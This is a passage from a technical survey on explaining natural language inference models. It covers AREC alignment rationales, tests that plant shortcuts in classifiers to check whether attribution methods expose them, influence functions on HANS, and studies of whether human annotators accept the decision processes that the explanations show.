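DiffMask keeps fewer pairs than AREC on SNLI for DA and ESIM, but its fidelity is far worse. Its rationales are shorter partly because they preserve less of the model's output. The fidelity gap is larger on unfamiliar data. For BERT on BNLI, DiffMask scores 2.67 and AREC scores 0.28, where lower is better. Jiang and colleagues suspect that DiffMask's network learns artifacts from its training set, so that its explanations reflect the dataset as well as the model. AREC starts over for each sentence pair and uses only the model.

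The comparison is somewhat circular, because AREC directly minimises losses for fidelity, compactness and contiguity and is then evaluated on the same measures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the measures are reasonable given their definitions. AORC isn't one of the three losses, but it uses the same distance between logits. The figures show that AREC's search finds small sets of links that preserve the output. They are weaker evidence that AREC describes the model more accurately than the other methods do.

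AREC doesn't optimise the readability ratings directly, but it was designed to favour few pairs and whole phrases to help readers. Its lead over DiffMask is large for BERT (3.98 against 3.08). For DA, the lead is 0.09 points, which is too little to mean much with two raters, who could probably also recognise the methods by their appearance. The ratings measure only how easy the explanations are to read. For HANS, Jiang and colleagues also asked annotators whether they accepted the decision process that the explanations described.

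### Pairwise explanations of current models

AREC needs access to the co-attention weights, so it cannot explain a model available only through a company's interface. It must also run the model many times under different masks. Jiang and colleagues left a version that works with any model for future work.

Researchers have since applied related methods to newer models. Sun's thesis reports that recent work has adapted single-word attribution to decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, and to answers of more than one word. Baniecki and colleagues measure interactions between words in language models trained to follow instructions. Their method takes any attribution, fixes a word such as *store*, and recomputes its score with different sets of the other words present. The average change when *street* joins the set is the influence of *street* on the score of *store*:

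φ(j→i) = average over sets S of [ φᵢ(S with i and j) − φᵢ(S with i) ]

A word's original score is the sum of its effect when it stands alone and the influences of all the other words on it. In the earlier example of x₁ + x₁x₂², the method splits the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ into 1 for x₁ alone and 0.33 for the influence of x₂. The whole score of x₂, 0.67, comes from the influence of x₁. But the method still produces a score for every pair, and a reader has to decide which pairs to take seriously.

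Sun and co-authors also use phrase pairs to improve written explanations. Their system, CLUE, uses the model's internal signals to find phrases in a claim and its evidence that agree or conflict. It then steers the model towards mentioning those phrases when explaining its uncertainty. CLUE is applied to fact-checking, which has the same three-way structure as NLI.

Sun's overview of word-pair and phrase-pair methods includes no search like AREC's for decoder-only models, and adapting AREC to them would not be simple. These models process text from left to right, so if the premise comes first, its words cannot attend to the hypothesis, and only one of AREC's two matrices has a counterpart. Information could also pass between the sentences through the instructions in the prompt and the words of the model's own answer, much as it does through the markers in BERT, and a mask over word pairs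 would not block any of these routes.

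## Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Fidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all measure how a model's output changes when part of its input is missing. They don't compare the explanation with the model's actual reason, because nobody knows that reason. Recent work often has the same limit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, tests attributions for language models by blanking the top-ranked words and measuring the change in the probability of the correct next word.

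To know which shortcut a model uses, researchers can plant one. They change the training data so that a rule they invented predicts the label, confirm that the model has learned the rule, and then check whether an explanation points to it. In these tests, explanations often expose a shortcut to people who already suspect it, but they have worked much less well for people who don't know what to look for.

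### Planted words in text classifiers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted shortcuts in three text classification datasets. SST2 contains short extracts from film reviews, IMDB contains much longer reviews, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments. None is an NLI dataset. Each item is a single text with one of two labels, so the tests provide no direct evidence about shortcuts that span a premise and a hypothesis.

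The planted words were artificial tokens, written here as #0 and #1, which never occur in the original texts. The team used them in three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** #0 anywhere in the text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token also occurs in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

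To create each item, the team inserted the tokens at random positions in a random text from the dataset and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's meaning. These items made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the team also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

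They then trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixed data, and a second copy of each on the original data. On a test set in which every item contained the shortcut, the models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while the copies trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels, so the models trained on mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts was at most 0.6 points lower on average, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

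Because the team knew which tokens formed each shortcut, it could grade each attribution method on two measures. Precision@k is the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If the two tokens of an ordered pair come first and ninth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9.

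The table gives precision for BERT and then for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text, and Integrated Gradients uses a masked or unknown word as its baseline.

| Method | Single token, SST2 | Token in context, SST2 | Ordered pair, SST2 | Token in context, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.66 |
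| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.31 / 0.92 | 0.35 / 0.35 |

No method did best on both models. The plain gradient found nearly every planted token in BERT but only about half of them in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding gave perfect precision on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts, but only 0.35 for a token in context in the long IMDB reviews. A method that passes the easiest test can still miss a slightly more complicated shortcut.

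Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient gives each word a list of numbers, which have to be combined into one score. Bastings and colleagues got the excellent BERT results by using the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). When they averaged the numbers instead, positive and negative values could cancel, and precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated Gradients found 71% of the single-token shortcuts in SST2 with a masked word as its baseline, but 29% with a baseline of zeros.

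These results also conflict with the deletion tests on e-SNLI, where DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME did far better than the plain gradient. The tasks differ, and the two teams may have condensed the gradient differently. Still, a method's rank evidently depends a good deal on the test.

Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and their shortcuts are extreme because the tokens do not occur in English and the rule always holds. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut in GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They inserted actors' names into IMDB reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones.

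Together, the two names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Putting the "bad" actor into a positive review still lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into a negative one lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Even an actor who appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, and with the expected label only 80% of the time, lowered accuracy by 4 points.

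The overlap heuristic has comparable support in MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419 training pairs with full overlap, about 0.6% of the training data, and 89% of these pairs are entailments. GPT-2's behaviour on film reviews makes it less surprising that a model could learn a shortcut from so few examples, though it can't establish what BERT does with sentence pairs.

Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that processed the names. They ran the model on a review with the planted name, replaced one component's output with its output for a neutral name, and measured how far the prediction moved. They found a few attention heads in the later layers that focus on the name and push the model towards a label. Their attribution method traces the output of such heads back to individual words. They report that it detects shortcuts well, and that switching off the heads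 greatly reduces the shortcut's effect with little other damage. But to find the heads, they had to know which name to replace.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

A high precision score means that the planted token is at the top of the list, but a person may still not recognise it as a problem when reading the list, or may not even choose a text that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image models in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

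The team trained models to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, to grade knee X-rays, and to recognise dog breeds. They planted a signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To confirm that a model used the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They called a model spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

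The study tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods produced a heat map over the image. A concept method called TCAV measured how strongly a prediction depended on a user-defined concept, such as "tag". The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on the prediction.

For attributions, the team measured how similar two heat maps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0. Three comparisons matter here:

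- **Known signal:** a spurious model's map for an image with the tag, against an ideal map that marks only the tag. High is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the maps of a spurious and a normal model for an image without the tag. High is bad, because nothing in the map would warn the user.
- **False alarm:** a normal model's map for an image with the tag, against the same ideal map. High is bad, because the map points to a signal that the model does not use.

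On the hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the known tag. A user who suspected the tag and chose an image containing it could probably have confirmed the suspicion. The methods were much less reliable for the blurred background, even when the team knew about it.

The false alarms are more damaging. On the dog images, the plain gradient's map for a spurious model had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map, compared with 0.76 for a normal model, which ignored the tag. A user could not have told from these maps which model relied on the tag. TCAV was less prone to false alarms, but it can only test concepts that someone has thought to define. Ranked training images included more tagged ones when the model was spurious, but only if the user started from a tagged image.

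Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives their median answers about the spurious model.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
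| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the model. Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave it a neutral 3 instead of a 4. But those who received influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their lower rating reflects general doubt, not discovery of the shortcut.

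Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures in this study are hard to interpret. In their own simulation, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for a perfect map. The original results are hard to interpret too. On the hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 on the cause-for-concern measure, within the 0.2 to 0.4 range that Adebayo and colleagues describe as weak similarity. So the two models' maps did differ, but not in a way that would lead a person to the tag.

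Cardozo and colleagues asked instead whether a program could use explanations to tell the two kinds of model apart. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier on the explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the explanations contained no usable information.

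On the 3dshapes dataset, the classifier used heat maps to identify spurious models with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. It was nearly as accurate on pictures that lacked the signal and came from classes unconnected with it, where the team could see nothing suspicious in the maps. On the dSprites dataset, its accuracy with heat maps was lower, at 0.72 to 0.83, and its accuracy with influential training examples was about the same or higher.

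The two studies are compatible. Explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people don't notice, but the classifier found those traces only after it had been trained on 140 models already known to have the shortcut or not. An engineer with one suspicious model has no such collection, and building one would require knowing which signal to plant.

### Tracing an NLI decision back to training examples

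Influential training examples are especially interesting for NLI, because a whole sentence pair can display a relation that a score for a single word can't. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. It avoids training the model again for every example. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied it to BERT. Up to a rescaling, the score of a training example z is:

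influence(z) = ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss, or error, on the training example, and L(test) is its loss on the test item, measured against the label the model predicted. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. A positive score means the example supports the prediction, so removing it should make the model less confident, while a negative score means the example opposes the prediction.

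The mathematics is exact only for simpler models than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining. They used 10,000 MultiNLI pairs for training, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, and 30 HANS items for testing. Removing the tenth of the training pairs with the most supportive scores reduced the model's confidence by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random tenth changed it by 0.1 points. The scores therefore identify training pairs that affect the model's confidence, but computing them for one test item took about ten minutes on a graphics processor of the time.

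One test item has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager." BERT correctly predicted entailment. In one of the training pairs that most supported this prediction, the premise and hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun." Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price." These pairs have nothing to do with managers or the passive voice, but as in the test item, the premise and hypothesis share many words. This suggests that BERT may have reached the right answer by relying on word overlap rather than meaning.

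To measure this pattern, the researchers plotted each training pair's influence against its share of overlapping words and fitted a curve. If strongly supportive and strongly opposing pairs both have high overlap, the curve is U-shaped and its quadratic coefficient is large. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for HANS items and 0.00065 for ordinary MultiNLI items. When the researchers added *not* to entailed HANS hypotheses, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and the one for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003, both as expected.

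The coefficient is hard to read as a measure of reliance because it was practically the same for HANS items that BERT labelled entailment and those it labelled non-entailment. Han and colleagues conclude that the model still recognised the overlap in the second group. But every HANS item has full overlap, so the result would look the same if influence functions simply favoured training pairs that resemble the test item. Han and colleagues also say that the presence of an artifact in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for reliance. They knew about the overlap heuristic beforehand, so their experiment confirms a suspicion but does not show how someone would form it.

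Somebody still has to work out what the influential examples have in common. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tried to make this easier by combining the two kinds of explanation. Their method retrieves influential training examples, then highlights the words that made each one influential.

This helps with overlap because training pairs usually contain some words that the two sentences don't share. If the highlights fall only on the shared words, the pattern becomes visible. In a HANS item, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so even a perfect highlight would mark the whole hypothesis.

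The team trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and examined HANS items that the model had wrongly labelled as entailment. They counted how often the top-ranked word in a retrieved training pair appeared in both sentences. The rate was 16.7% for a random baseline, 37.9% when a variant of influence functions chose the pairs, and 71.6% when the method took the closest training pairs by Euclidean distance. Part of the 71.6% may come from the choice of pairs, because almost any word counts as a success when a pair's two sentences overlap almost completely.

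### Shortcuts that explanations did help to find

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for artifacts that nobody had reported before. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, they collected the words with the highest scores in misclassified tweets, which included punctuation marks and common words such as *you* and *is*. They then replaced these words with a mask and ran the model again. Masking *you* changed 13.6% of predictions and masking an exclamation mark changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. They had noticed nothing unusual when they looked at retrieved training examples without highlights.

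In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the researchers read the influential examples for questions that the model had got wrong. Many had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Rewording such questions to "Is X and Y the same?" should not affect the answer, but it changed 10% of the predictions. When the researchers instead asked "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, only 23% changed. The model was evidently not following the meaning of the question closely.

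These are real discoveries, but they were made by experienced researchers who concentrated on errors in datasets where they already expected to find something. Some words on the hate-speech list also may not be artifacts. *White* and *trash* both appear on it, and together they form an insult. For both discoveries, the convincing evidence came from changing the input afterwards, and the explanation mainly helped the researchers choose what to change.

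In a small experiment, the same team tested a case between known and unknown shortcuts. They planted neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students knew they were looking for words that correlated with the label, but not which words, and they could test guesses by typing in their own reviews. With influential training examples alone, they identified 3.7% of the planted words, and most gave up early. They found 31.6% with Integrated Gradients and 47.0% with the combined method, so even with the best explanations they missed more than half. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, and Bastings and colleagues argue that the team's gradient settings were poor ones for BERT.

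Glockner and colleagues used rationales to make a different sort of discovery about MultiRC, a reading dataset in which every question is supposed to require at least two sentences of a passage. Their model judged the proposed answers with 66.8% accuracy, even though it based each prediction on one sentence. A BERT model that received the whole passage scored 67.7%, and always giving the more common label would have scored 57.2%.

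The sentences that the model selected when it accepted an answer tended to share many words with that answer. Glockner and colleagues then built a classifier whose only inputs were one sentence's overlap with the question and its overlap with the answer. It reached an F1 score of 69.7 on the 2,314 test items (out of 4,848) that all three of their one-sentence models had solved. BERT scored 93.3 on the same items, but only 11.8 on the 641 that none of the three had solved. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so this gap probably overstates how much BERT depends on the shortcut.

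A reader could see that something was wrong without suspecting word overlap. A person can't soundly answer a question about two sentences from only one of them, so the correct answers were suspicious once the rationales were known to be complete. This check works only for models that can use nothing outside the rationale.

Sentence rationales also missed a shortcut. On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, Glockner and colleagues gave their model the option of selecting no sentence and judging the claim by its wording alone. The model rarely did so, but its F1 score fell from 90.1 on the ordinary test to 65.1 on a version in which giveaway phrases in the claims no longer predict the label. It had probably relied on such phrases while also selecting a sensible sentence.

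### Which explanations can display which shortcuts

An explanation can only show a shortcut that its units can represent. The likely results for the main NLI shortcuts are as follows.

| What the model relies on | Scores for single words | Word pairs | Influential training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giveaway word, such as *nobody* | A high score for that word | Few pairs or none | Items with the same word and label |
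| Lexical overlap | High scores for most words | Identical words matched | Pairs with high overlap on unrelated subjects |
| The length of the hypothesis | No particular word stands out | No particular pair stands out | Hypotheses of similar length, which are easy to miss |

The experiments support only some of these entries. Bastings and colleagues showed that attributions can find single words, though not in NLI, and the two studies of HANS found overlap in training examples. The other entries follow from how the methods work. Bastings and colleagues did not test overlap because they considered highlights unsuitable for it. They also doubted that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule among a dozen highlighted words.

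An alignment rationale can show that the model matched identical words. For example, HANS pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the false hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." A rationale that aligns *doctor* with *doctor*, *paid* with *paid* and *actor* with *actor* looks like the overlap heuristic, because it leaves out *was* and *by*, the words that reverse the roles. But in BERT, *was* and *by* can still affect the representation of *paid* through attention inside the premise, which AREC does not mask. A model that handled the passive correctly could therefore produce the same three pairs. To attribute them to the heuristic, the reader also needs to know that the predicted label was wrong.

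If a model relies on a cue in the hypothesis alone, AREC's rationale should be empty or nearly empty. If the output doesn't depend on the premise at all, an empty mask makes all three of AREC's losses zero, and no other mask can do better. This is an inference from the method's objective, not an experimental result.

An empty rationale would be a useful warning for a contradiction, since a hypothesis can only contradict something that the premise states. It would be ambiguous for a neutral label, because neutral hypotheses often contain a detail with no counterpart in the premise. A sound decision might then also need few links, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from one based on the word *tall*. With BERT, the mask might also be empty even if the model compared the two sentences through the special markers.

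Some methods based on word pairs could not give this warning. *Rationalizing Text Matching* (2020) describes models for e-SNLI that predict the label from a sparse set of matched words. Some versions fix the number of matches in advance, so one that predicted "contradiction" because of *nobody* would still have to show some pairs, and a reader might mistake them for the reason.

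## What happens when people judge a model's decision process directly?

Nobody has marked the correct word pairs in HANS, so a program cannot grade alignment rationales by comparing them with human ones. Jiang and colleagues instead showed AREC's rationales to two people and asked whether they agreed with the model's decision process. The share of yes answers is the human agreement ratio. On items where the overlap heuristic gives the right label, one of the three models had almost perfect accuracy but an agreement ratio of 42%. The other two had ratios above 90% on those items, although both did badly on items where the heuristic fails.

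### One yes-or-no question

The check had five steps:

1. The team trained DA, ESIM and BERT on SNLI. (McCoy and colleagues had used MultiNLI, so the HANS accuracies of the two studies differ somewhat.)
2. It drew 300 random items from HANS. A footnote gives the number as "10 examples per heuristic", but three heuristics would then yield only 30 items. Ten from each of the 30 subcases is the reading that fits, and it gives 150 entailed and 150 non-entailed items.
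3. AREC extracted an alignment rationale for the model's decision on each item.
4. Two annotators answered yes or no: do you agree with the decision process that this explanation shows?
5. The team averaged the two annotators' shares of yes answers, separately for each model and label.

With yes₁ and yes₂ as the number of rationales that each annotator accepted, the result for one model and one label is:

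human agreement ratio = (yes₁ + yes₂) / (2 × 150)

The question is about the links between words, so annotators could reject the process behind a correct label or accept the process behind a wrong one, and they did both.

### Which rationales the annotators should accept

According to an appendix to the paper, annotators should accept a rationale only if it contains all the alignments needed for the correct prediction.

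Jiang and colleagues illustrate the rule with the premise "The professor in front of the bankers saw the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The professor saw the lawyer", which follows from it. For DA, AREC's rationale pairs *professor* with *professor* and *lawyer* with *lawyer*, but not *saw* with *saw*. Someone who saw only the two noun pairs could correctly guess "entailment". But those pairs would also match if the premise said the professor thanked the lawyer, and then the hypothesis would not follow. A sound decision has to compare the verbs, so this rationale fails the rule.

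The rule doesn't distinguish a missing pair from a wrong one, since either can make a rationale incomplete. Jiang and colleagues conclude from DA's low agreement that it usually reaches right predictions with wrong alignments. But in their example, both pairs are correct and the fault is that a pair is missing. The rule also doesn't cover a rationale that contains every necessary pair and several irrelevant ones.

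Demanding complete rationales conflicts with AREC's preference for short ones. When that preference is set to its strongest, each extra pair adds 0.15 to the total loss. Leaving aside the preference for whole phrases, the search therefore keeps a pair only if doing so brings the logits more than 0.15 closer to their original values. If DA did compare the verbs but the nouns already accounted for nearly all of its confidence, the rationale could still omit *saw*–*saw*.

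The length of the rationales may therefore affect the verdicts. On HANS, AREC kept 6.1% of the word pairs for DA, 8.6% for BERT and 12.4% for ESIM. For the professor item, which has 66 possible pairs, these averages would be about four, six and eight pairs. DA's rationales had the least room to include everything the rule requires. They may have been short because DA really does need few pairs, which the check is meant to test, but we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether that or AREC's trimming is the reason.

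### Guessing the label is an easier test

Jiang and colleagues distinguish their question from "human accuracy", which measures whether people can predict the correct label from the rationale alone. They take that measure from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). In that paper, Jain, Pinter and colleagues built text classifiers using the two-network design of Lei and co-authors, and tested the extracted text by replacing the second network with people.

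They took 100 test items from a set of film reviews and 100 from MultiRC, the reading dataset. The classifier's extracts and the random extracts are continuous spans of text, about 30% of a review or 20% of a MultiRC passage. Three Mechanical Turk workers saw each extract, chose a label (positive or negative for a review, true or false for a proposed answer) and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The table gives the accuracy of the majority choice.

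| Text shown to the workers | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale marked by people | 99% | 87% |
| Best extract from the classifier | 92% | 69% |
| Random extract | 84% | 65% |

People labelled 84% of film reviews correctly from a random third of the text. They were nearly as confident with random extracts (3.18 on average) as with the classifier's (3.31). Reviews repeat their verdict, and readers are good at filling gaps, so high human accuracy doesn't show that an extract contains everything needed for a sound decision. On MultiRC, the classifier's extracts were only four points better than random ones.

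The problem could be worse for NLI, because a reader who sees two matching nouns can fill in the missing verb without noticing. The completeness rule requires the annotator to notice that the verb is missing. The drawback is that the annotator must decide which pairs are necessary, whereas a program can score a guessed label against the dataset.

### Correct labels with rejected processes

The accuracies in this table cover all of HANS, and the agreement ratios cover the sampled items. All figures are percentages.

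| Model | Accuracy, entailed items | Agreement, entailed items | Accuracy, other items | Agreement, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 96.94 | 41.67 | 2.47 | 9.33 |
| ESIM | 99.35 | 91.33 | 1.51 | 24.00 |
| BERT | 99.56 | 94.00 | 16.59 | 27.33 |

On entailed items, accuracy hardly distinguishes the three models. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often a correct label went with a rejected process, but the two percentages set a minimum. If 96.94% of DA's labels are right and annotators reject 58.33% of its processes, the two groups add up to more than 100% and must overlap:

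right label and rejected process ≥ 96.94 + 58.33 − 100 = 55.27%

So for at least 55% of the entailed items, DA gave the right label by a process the annotators rejected. The same calculation gives minimums of about 8% for ESIM (99.35 + 8.67 − 100) and 6% for BERT (99.56 + 6.00 − 100). The true figures can't be much higher, because annotators rejected only 58% of DA's processes, 9% of ESIM's and 6% of BERT's.

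This assumes each model was as accurate on the sample as on the full set. DA would then have mislabelled about five of 150 entailed items. If it had mislabelled ten, the minimum would still be 52%.

The gap between ESIM and BERT is too small to interpret. It is 2.7 points, or four items out of 150, and the standard error of the difference is about three points. DA differs from both by roughly 50 points, which is far larger than sampling error.

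These estimates apply to HANS itself. The 150 entailed items come from 15 templates, and sentences built from the same template differ mostly in their nouns and verbs. If DA ignores the verb in one sentence, it probably does so in most others from that template. A different set of sentence structures could give quite different ratios, and Jiang and colleagues do not break their results down by subcase.

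The check found a weakness in DA that its accuracy on entailed items doesn't reveal, but it found no such weakness in ESIM or BERT. Matching each word to the same word in the other sentence is a good way to justify "The professor saw the lawyer", so a model that follows the overlap heuristic can produce a rationale that people accept. Even DA's accepted rationales don't show who saw whom, since McCoy and colleagues point out that the model has no information about word order.

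### Accepted processes with wrong labels

Agreement falls sharply for all three models on the non-entailed items, where the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues report that the models tend to match identical words regardless of their role in the sentence. In their example, the premise is "The president advised the doctor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor advised the president", and the model matches *doctor* with *doctor* and *president* with *president*. They argue that it should match *president* in the premise with *doctor* in the hypothesis, because both are the subject of *advised*. They later use this idea in a repair.

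But agreement is still higher than accuracy for every model, so some of the accepted processes must have led to wrong labels. Subtracting accuracy from agreement shows that this happened on at least 6.9% of the items for DA, 22.5% for ESIM and 10.7% for BERT. ESIM probably labelled only two or three of the 150 sampled items correctly, yet annotators accepted 24% of its processes, the equivalent of 36 items, so nearly all of these must have ended in the wrong answer.

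A process that contains everything needed for the correct label can still produce the wrong one, probably because some HANS items depend on a word with no match in the other sentence. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept." A careful reader would match *artist* with *artist* and *slept* with *slept*, as the model does, and then take account of *if*. An alignment rationale cannot show that last step, so an annotator could reasonably approve of both pairs and the model could still choose the wrong label.

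The items built around the constituent heuristic are mostly of this kind, with words such as *if*, *unless*, *or* and *probably* in the premise. They make up a third of the non-entailed items. If annotators accepted most of them and few of the others, the result would be close to the 24% and 27% for ESIM and BERT. This is a guess without results for each subcase, but it fits what Jiang and colleagues say about these items, which is that alignments alone cannot handle them.

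Here the guessing test would have been stricter than the completeness rule, because a person who saw only *artist*–*artist* and *slept*–*slept* would probably say "entailment" and be marked wrong.

BERT correctly labels 43% of the non-entailed overlap items, but only 3% of the subsequence items and 4% of the constituent items. So it may have had acceptable reasons for some of its correct labels on the overlap items, where word order decides the answer. The published figures can't confirm this because they don't link the annotators' verdicts to individual predictions.

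### Agreement and accuracy across models

Jiang and colleagues conclude from all their datasets together that finding the right alignments is closely related to accuracy. The relation is clearest on BNLI and loose on HANS. Averaged over the two HANS labels, DA and ESIM are almost equally accurate (49.7% and 50.4%), but their agreement ratios are 25.5% and 57.7%. On non-entailed items, ESIM is slightly less accurate than DA but has more than twice the agreement. The ratio evidently measures something that accuracy does not, but three models are too few to show how the two are related in general.

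*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (2020) compared more models, including two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. It measured how closely the importance a model gives to its input matches people's explanations of how they expected models to behave. The researchers expected models with a closer match to rely less on crude heuristics and so do better on HANS, but they found no correlation between the closeness of the match and performance on HANS.

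This does not directly contradict the yes-or-no results, because nobody in that study judged a decision process. The researchers suggest that the two measures rest on different definitions of human-like behaviour. HANS targets general rules that someone can state in a sentence, while the explanations came from untrained annotators and each concerned a single example. AREC's check falls between the two, because annotators apply a stated rule to one example at a time.

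### Two annotators and no measure of their agreement

Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the two postgraduates who rated readability also judged the HANS items, or how the annotators learned the acceptance rule.

They also don't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other on HANS. The annotators must have disagreed at least once, because DA's 41.67% on entailed items corresponds to 125 yes answers out of 300, and that number would be even if they had always given the same verdict. The 125 yes answers could come from 62 rationales that both accepted and one that only one accepted, or from 125 rationales that only one of them accepted. In the second case, the ratio would depend more on the annotators than on the model.

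Some disagreement is likely because the rule leaves "needed" to individual judgment. Ray Choudhury and colleagues trained three professional annotators on 200 items from each of two datasets, with two rounds of feedback, and had them mark related phrases in SNLI pairs. For the smallest meaningful phrases, a single annotator marked 4,046 of the pairs, while all three marked only 831. Part of the difference comes from small variations in where a phrase begins or ends. But the annotators also gave complementary reasons, which suggests that people may not agree on one complete list of necessary alignments.

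The two teams seem to disagree about what a correct alignment is. To save work, Ray Choudhury and colleagues had a program link identical words in the two sentences as synonyms. In the example of the president and the doctor, this would create exactly the links that Jiang and colleagues consider mistaken. Both positions are defensible, because a reader may match *doctor* with *doctor* and then notice that the roles have changed, or match the two subjects and notice that they are different people. An annotator who reasons the first way could accept a rationale that one who reasons the second way would reject.

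It is also unclear whether the annotators were given the correct labels. The rule refers to the correct prediction, so without the labels they had to work it out themselves, which is not trivial. Mechanical Turk workers were 76% accurate on HANS after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 people for failing at least one very simple control question. For example, the premise "The senators paid in the office danced" does not entail the hypothesis "The senators paid in the office." An annotator who misses that the senators received the money will think it does, and will approve of a model that simply matches the words.

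If the annotators did have the labels, their judgments could have been biased. A model's reasons look better to people who know its answer is right, and people who know it is wrong look for faults. This bias could account for part of BERT's drop from 94% to 27%, but it can't explain DA's 42% on entailed items, where nearly every answer was right and the bias would have raised agreement. The paper doesn't report whether the annotators saw the model's answer or knew which model had produced it.

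HANS would allow a more rigorous version of the check with little work. Someone could list the necessary word pairs once for each of the 30 templates, and a program could then test whether a rationale contains them. This would work for any number of items, and disagreements about which pairs are necessary would be limited to 30 lists that anyone could inspect.

### Similar checks on newer models

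No one appears to have published a repeat of the yes-or-no check on a newer model. Ray Choudhury and colleagues studied six models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, but they tested whether the models relied on phrase pairs that people had marked in advance. Their annotators knew the correct label because their job was to justify it, and never judged a model's own reasons.

*MorphNLI* (2025) comes closer. Its method changes the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits and uses these steps to explain the label. Four evaluators scored such explanations, as well as GPT-4o's reasoning, from 0 (completely incorrect) to 2 (correct). An explanation scores 1 if it has correct elements but leaves out necessary information or adds something extraneous. The scale therefore covers irrelevant additions, which the rule for AREC doesn't mention, and the professor example would probably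 have scored 1 instead of a no.

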